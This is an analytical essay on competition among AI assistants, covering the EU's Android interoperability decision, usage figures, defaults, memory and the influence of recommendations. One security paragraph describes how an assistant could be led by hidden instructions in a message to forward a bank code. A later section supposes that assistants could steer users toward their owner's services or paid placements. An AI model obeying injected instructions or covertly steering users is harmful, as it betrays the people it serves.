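Google must provide most of this in the next major version of Android, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, so that someone could use one for music and another for messages.

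The decision bars Google from limiting these features to the phone's default assistant, which weakens the link between a paid default and an assistant's abilities. Manufacturers can still make money from defaults, so Samsung could sell the default position to Google, but a customer could give Claude the same access as Gemini. She would have to install Claude and agree to each kind of access, and the experiments on search suggest that many people would not.

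The decision is binding, but the proceedings could not lead to a fine because the European Commission did not accuse Google of breaking the law. The separate order to share search data, issued the same day, applies from January 2027. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that chatbots with a search function can receive the data.

### Security, privacy and the cost of opening up

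Siddiqui reported that Google's main objection to the Android decision is that it risks a security catastrophe. The danger is real, because an assistant that reads email and controls other apps might follow instructions a criminal has hidden in a message, such as an instruction to forward a bank code. Gemini carries the same risk, but Google can at least inspect and repair its own product.

The argument applies to some features much better than others. Timothy Nibeaudeau, who develops the Android app for the home automation system Home Assistant, told the Commission that Google had no good reason to restrict wake-word detection to its own assistant (Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*). Constant listening raises privacy concerns, but a wake word does not let an app spend money or read messages. The Commission partly followed this distinction when it divided the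 features. It is less clear why live access to the camera and microphone needs no certification, although users must consent to it on the same terms as for Google's services.

Certification also creates a problem, because Google helps decide which of its competitors pass. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies. Some of the criteria are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

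The Commission had been stricter in an earlier decision about Apple, holding that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from access. It may have concluded that software able to act across a whole phone is riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case. That distinction is reasonable, but much then depends on how Google writes the rules. If Gemini would fail a test that Google sets for others, the test probably protects Google more than its users. Google must publish a draft of the rules by February 2027 and begin taking applications in May, with a decision due within four weeks of each one.

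In September Google challenged both July decisions in court, arguing that sharing search data could give rivals people's personal queries without enough anonymization (Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Removing names does not solve this, since a query can identify the person who typed it. The Commission replies that its method has several layers of protection, that privacy experts helped design it, and that Google may check a recipient for serious security risks before sending any data. The Commission can also change the method if outside tests reveal weaknesses.

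Google bears most of the cost of opening Android because it must build, document and support the features for free. Phone makers do not have to add new chips, because the decision covers only what a device can already do. Google must also give rivals any improvement to these features as soon as its own services get it, which could make Google less eager to invest in them. But better assistants of any brand make Android phones more attractive, and Google earns money from searches on those phones.

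European users may also get new features late. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that Apple blamed the DMA in June for delaying its new Siri in the EU, and that the Commission rejected the accusation the next day. The delay could mean that Apple needed time to make its features safe for outside companies to use, or that it hoped disappointed customers would put pressure on the Commission.

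## Where assistants differ from search engines

ChatGPT became the most widely used AI assistant although few phones or browsers made it the default. No rival has overtaken Google's search engine that way in the United States since Google became dominant, so the history of search defaults may be a poor guide to assistants. But most people had never used an assistant like ChatGPT when it appeared, and every later assistant has had to compete with it.

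### What ChatGPT's success proves

ChatGPT went from fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. OpenAI had some help with distribution, and Mehta listed Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft among its partners. But ChatGPT was famous before Apple put it in Siri, and Apple's customers mostly preferred the separate app, so these deals cannot explain much of the growth.

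People looked for ChatGPT because it could do things their search engine could not, such as draft a letter or fix code. Google users had no such reason to try Bing. Most thought it was a worse version of what they already had, and few tried it until the economists paid them to. A new assistant today is closer to Bing's position, because the company behind it has to persuade people who already have ChatGPT that it is worth the trouble.

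ChatGPT also grew alongside Google Search without replacing it. The research company Similarweb found a 95 percent overlap between users of the two (EMARKETER, *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*). In October 2026, Google's chief executive said that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). It is hard to tell how many questions have moved from search engines to assistants. One widely reported study of AI use dropped its comparison with search engines in November because it could no longer make it reliably (Southern, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, 2026). ChatGPT is therefore strong evidence that a new kind of product can spread without defaults, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer can beat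 the default product in its own category.

People who haven't yet taken up an assistant may also differ from those who have. According to the research company Comscore, 35 percent of desktop users and 29 percent of mobile users visited an assistant in June 2026 (Keys, 2026). Anyone who wanted an assistant enough to look for one has probably found one by now. Many of the rest may use whatever their phone offers, in which case defaults will matter more for them than they did for ChatGPT's first billion users.

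### User numbers in 2025 and 2026

When Mehta decided on remedies, he had Google's estimate of how many queries each assistant received on March 28, 2025. ChatGPT was far ahead, and even Meta AI, with over 200 million queries, was ahead of Gemini. The companies now publish user numbers instead. OpenAI's figure is in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google's is in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Comscore counts the prompts that members of its American panel send to seven assistants.

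| Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.2 billion | 140 million | Queries in a day, estimated by Google |
| January 2026 | 70% | 17% | Share of US prompts, from Comscore |
| June 2026 | 50% | 30% | Share of US prompts, from Comscore |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | People in a week, across OpenAI's products |
| October 2026 | – | Over 1 billion | People in a month, Gemini app |

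The figure 1.2 billion appears twice for ChatGPT by coincidence, since the first is a number of queries and the second is a number of people. The last two rows compare ChatGPT's weekly users with Gemini's monthly users, so they don't show that Gemini has nearly caught up. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least as large as its weekly total, and is probably much larger. Someone who opened Gemini once in a month also counts the same as someone who used it every hour. Google publishes no daily figure for Gemini, though it said in July that daily users had tripled in a year (Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*).

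Outside estimates do not always match the companies' own figures. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May 2026, more than two months before OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion.

Prompt counts are the closest thing to a like-for-like measure. In March 2025, Gemini received about one prompt for every nine that ChatGPT received. By June 2026, it received three for every five, at least in the United States. The comparison is rough because Google and Comscore used different methods, and Comscore gave no margin of error. But Comscore's panel had between 500,000 and 1 million members (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*), and the change is too big to be an accident of sampling. ChatGPT still leads, but by much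 less than when Mehta wrote his opinion.

### How much of Gemini's growth came from placement

Product improvements best explain the timing of Gemini's growth. From August to November 2025, as Google's new image editor became popular, Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30 percent and ChatGPT's by about 6 percent, according to Sensor Tower estimates in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s user growth has slowed*. Google credited the editor with 23 million new users by September (9to5Google, 2025). That was under 4 percent of the app's 650 million monthly users by then, so the editor explains only part of the growth. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that people had been using the app much more since the release of its Gemini 3 model.

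Gemini also grew on computers, where the Samsung deal could not have helped. Keys reports that its desktop conversations rose from 8 million to 89 million in a year. However, Google can promote Gemini in Chrome and on its search page, so placement may have contributed to the desktop growth too.

Anthropic has no phone, browser or search engine with a large audience, yet Claude's share of prompts in Comscore's panel rose from 2 to 11 percent in the first half of 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. An assistant could evidently take users from ChatGPT that year without owning a platform, which weakens the argument that Gemini needed one.

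The best evidence that placement matters comes from Android, where about twice as many American users reached Gemini through the operating system as through its app, according to the same Sensor Tower estimates. 9to5Google noted that Google's monthly total probably counts only the separate app, so it may leave out many of the people placement affects most. If so, placement could be very important to Gemini's total use but explain little of the monthly total's rise to a billion.

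Placement and quality can also reinforce each other. A person who ignored the Gemini button in 2024 might have tried it after a friend showed her a photo edited with Gemini, and the button would have made that easy. Comparing Gemini's growth on Android phones with its growth on iPhones, where owners have to download it, would help separate the two effects, but Google has not published that comparison. The available figures suggest that better products started most of the growth, but they do not show how much smaller it would have been without Android.

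### What an assistant remembers

A search engine can find a shop's opening hours with little information about the person asking. An assistant can store what its user tells it and use that in later answers. After a year, it might have a record of her allergies, her children's ages and how she likes her emails written, while a better assistant from another company would have none of this.

In the search experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching search engines took less than a cent's worth of effort. Teaching a new assistant could take hours. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several assistants, describes a man who stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because training another would be too much work. He said Gemini knew that he loved birds, whereas Claude "would just think I'm a weirdo". This is only one man's account, and there is no good estimate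 of how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory, or how much they would want to be paid to give it up.

Because assistants remember their users, it is more valuable to be a person's first assistant and less valuable to be the default on her next phone. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years is less likely to switch because her new phone has a Gemini button. If she has never used an assistant and starts with Gemini, its memory of her helps Google keep her as a user. Google also has a head start with many newcomers because it can draw on years of their email and photos if they agree. Letting people move these memories between assistants would reduce the first assistant's advantage, provided the new one could interpret them.

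### Using several assistants

People can try a second assistant without giving up the first. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a recipe and Claude for help with a spreadsheet on the same afternoon. This makes defaults less powerful because users can more easily find out that another product is better. Most Google users never compared Google with Bing.

Surveys differ widely on how common it is to use more than one assistant. Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot, reported in *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* that respondents had regularly used an average of 4.2 chatbots at some time, but that the typical respondent used only one daily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 mostly tech-savvy people, of whom 67 percent had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 48 percent Gemini and 25 percent Claude. PYMNTS found that 60 percent of AI users turned to ChatGPT for shopping and 57 percent to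 Gemini, so at least 17 percent used both.

Records of what people do on their phones show much less variety. Apptopia, which tracks app use, found that 86 percent of chatbot app users in the second quarter of 2026 relied on one app, 11 percent on two and 3 percent on three or more. These figures count an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month. When Apptopia included apps opened just once, many more people appeared to use several. The figures may miss a person who uses ChatGPT on her phone and Claude in a browser at work, but they suggest that most people try several assistants and settle on one.

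Users can still switch assistants quickly. In early 2026, Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States after the Defense Department blacklisted its maker, while ChatGPT's daily uninstalls tripled in a month after OpenAI announced a deal with the department (EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*). Neither shift involved a change in defaults. Some of Claude's new users may not have stayed, since its desktop conversations fell from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June, although Gemini also slowed in early summer.

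Developers have even more freedom. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that popular apps built on AI models typically used a mix of models from different companies. This is evidence about competition to supply models, but only weak evidence about how phone owners choose an assistant.

PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* draws the opposite conclusion about phones. Among people who used a built-in assistant, 40 percent used ChatGPT, 40 percent Gemini and 37 percent Google Assistant, and PYMNTS attributes the even split to distribution. That explains the use of Google Assistant well, since it was an old product that Google was about to retire, but not the use of ChatGPT, which most of those phones did not offer first.

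### Subscriptions and the cost of an answer

Google Search is free, so a rival can't win its users with a lower price. Many companies charge for the better versions of their AI assistants. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT has shown a clear preference and is unlikely to switch to Gemini just because it came with her new phone. Subscription income also lets a company grow without first building an advertising business as large as Google's, which Microsoft never managed to do with Bing.

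But most people don't pay for assistants. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Subscriptions therefore make distribution matter less for a small group of committed users, who may account for a large part of the income. Defaults have more influence over everyone else.

Companies can also distribute assistants through subscriptions. Alphabet had more than 325 million paid consumer subscriptions by early 2026, mainly for online storage and YouTube, and it can add Gemini to plans that people already buy for other reasons. OpenAI is trying something similar through partners. In September, it announced that subscribers could sign in to 16 partners' products and use their ChatGPT allowance there (赛博禅心, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026). This gives them less reason to buy a second subscription.

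An assistant's answer also costs more to produce than a search engine's page of links, because a large model has to generate it. A default can therefore lose money by bringing in more questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 free answers cost $8 to produce and bring in $5 from advertising. A default that adds 1,000 questions then loses the company $3 before it pays the phone maker anything. If the cost fell by 78 percent, to $1.76, the same questions would bring in $3.24 more than they cost, and the company could afford to bid for the default.

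Google reported a fall of exactly that size in the cost of serving Gemini during 2025 (Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*). Rijo reports that Google has nevertheless limited free users of the Gemini app to the lightest of its three models since October 9, 2026. Google gave no reason, but cost is an obvious one. The limit also makes the default less effective at promoting Gemini, since people who try it because it is on their phone see its weakest version.

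For now, the cost of generating answers reduces what a default is worth and favours companies that can afford to lose money on free users. Both effects should shrink as costs fall and advertising grows. *Comscore tracks sponsored ChatGPT ads as hotel presence hits 24% in May* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sponsored links appeared with 6 percent of hotel-related ChatGPT prompts early in 2026 and 24 percent by May. In 2025, Mehta had found that people did not commonly use chatbots for commercial queries. As that changes, an assistant's default position will become worth buying for the same reason as the default search position in Safari.

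### Learning from conversations

Enforcers fear that the most popular assistant will improve fastest because it sees the most conversations. No one has publicly measured how much an assistant improves with more conversations, whereas for search there is an estimate that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. In December 2024, OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 percent of the US market, with Gemini at 7 percent and Claude at 3 percent. Both rivals gained on ChatGPT over the next 18 months. This is some indirect evidence that having the most conversations is not decisive, since ChatGPT should otherwise have pulled further ahead.

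They may have caught up partly because some ways of improving a model need few users. Companies can hire experts to write and grade answers, or let a model practise on programming problems that a computer can check. Those methods work less well for questions of taste, such as which restaurant suits a first date, where the reactions of millions of people might be hard to replace. The evidence so far suggests that distribution, through the conversations a model can learn from, matters less to its general ability than the enforcers expect. We can't conclude much from this evidence about recommendations, and it doesn't apply to finding current information, for which an assistant still needs a web index.

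### Acting in other apps

An assistant that only answers questions works about as well in a downloaded app as it does when opened with a phone's side button, but one that carries out tasks in other apps depends on the company that owns the phone's operating system for access. This dependence is the difference from search that most clearly makes distribution matter more.

Google and OpenAI are moving in this direction. In October, Google's chief executive said people were already using Gemini for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", in which the assistant takes a series of actions. OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September, at first only for customers on expensive plans. But neither company has published how often people let an assistant act in other apps, so claims about how much this access matters in 2026 are mostly forecasts.

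An assistant can also avoid the phone's restrictions by running on another computer. OpenAI's coding agent runs on the company's servers and keeps working after the user closes her laptop, and developers can build agents that operate a computer. Such an agent could book a train on the railway's website without using the phone's apps. It would still need the user's passwords or permission, and it could not easily read a text message or a shop's app-only offer. If most services remain available on the web, owning the operating system will be less of an advantage than the European Commission expects.

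### What a default assistant could steer

A company that provides someone's usual assistant gains influence over what she buys and reads. When she asks for a hotel in Chicago, the assistant selects which hotels to mention. If she lets it make the booking, it may also choose the travel site that earns the commission. It could also favour its owner's maps or payment service. The company's influence extends to news, which 13 percent of American adults get from chatbots, according to a February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026).

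The best measurements of this kind of influence come from search. The Commission fined Google in 2017 over its shopping service, objecting that Google had moved rival comparison sites down the results, often by several places, while showing its own service in eye-catching boxes. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of how position affects traffic. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with an experiment that did not need Google's cooperation.

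More than 80 people installed a browser extension and kept searching as usual. Over five months, they made about 57,000 searches. Each time, the extension chose at random how to arrange the page. It might leave the results alone, swap the first with the second or third, or combine a swap with ads or shopping boxes. The researchers then calculated

effect = (share of searches in which people click a result in its new position) − (share in which they click it in its usual position).

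Google's top result lost 42 percent of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than half when it moved down two. With ads or shopping boxes added as well, it lost 66 percent. At those rates, a link that 50 of every 100 people normally click would get 29 clicks in second place, and 17 once the boxes appeared. If people knew what they wanted and looked for it, moving the link would not change how many of them clicked it.

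The study had few participants, and the researchers measured clicks, not purchases. But they tested only modest changes to the page, so a search company that wanted to divert traffic could probably divert more. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, though the participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

An assistant might steer people more strongly than a search engine because it shows fewer alternatives. When a search engine moves a hotel from first to second place, the hotel stays on the page and still gets more than half of its original clicks. An assistant that recommends only one hotel sends the second one no traffic unless the user asks for other options. If the assistant also books the room, the user may not know there were other options.

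Shoppers who use an assistant also have some protection that a list of links doesn't give them. They can ask why it picked a hotel, set a price limit, or put the same question to another assistant. Several people in *One Is Not Enough* checked answers this way, and one pasted ChatGPT's claims into Gemini to look for evidence. Most people probably won't do that for a small purchase like toothpaste. It is still unknown whether one answer steers people more than ten links do, because no published experiment has secretly changed an assistant's recommendations and tracked what people buy.

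*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked what people did on the web after an assistant named a brand. ChatGPT's users followed up more often than Gemini's, mostly because the two assistants had different users. People who used both responded about equally to a recommendation from either. This suggests the influence doesn't depend on special trust in ChatGPT, and a company could gain much of it by making its assistant the one people happen to use.

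Steering would also be harder to prove than it was in the shopping case. The Commission could see where Google placed rival sites on its results page, but an assistant may recommend different hotels to two people because it has stored the fact that one of them travels with a dog. The owner of a hotel that stops appearing cannot easily tell whether the assistant left it out as unsuitable or because a competitor paid to replace it. To find out, an investigator would have to ask the same question many times from accounts with identical histories, or get access to the company's records.
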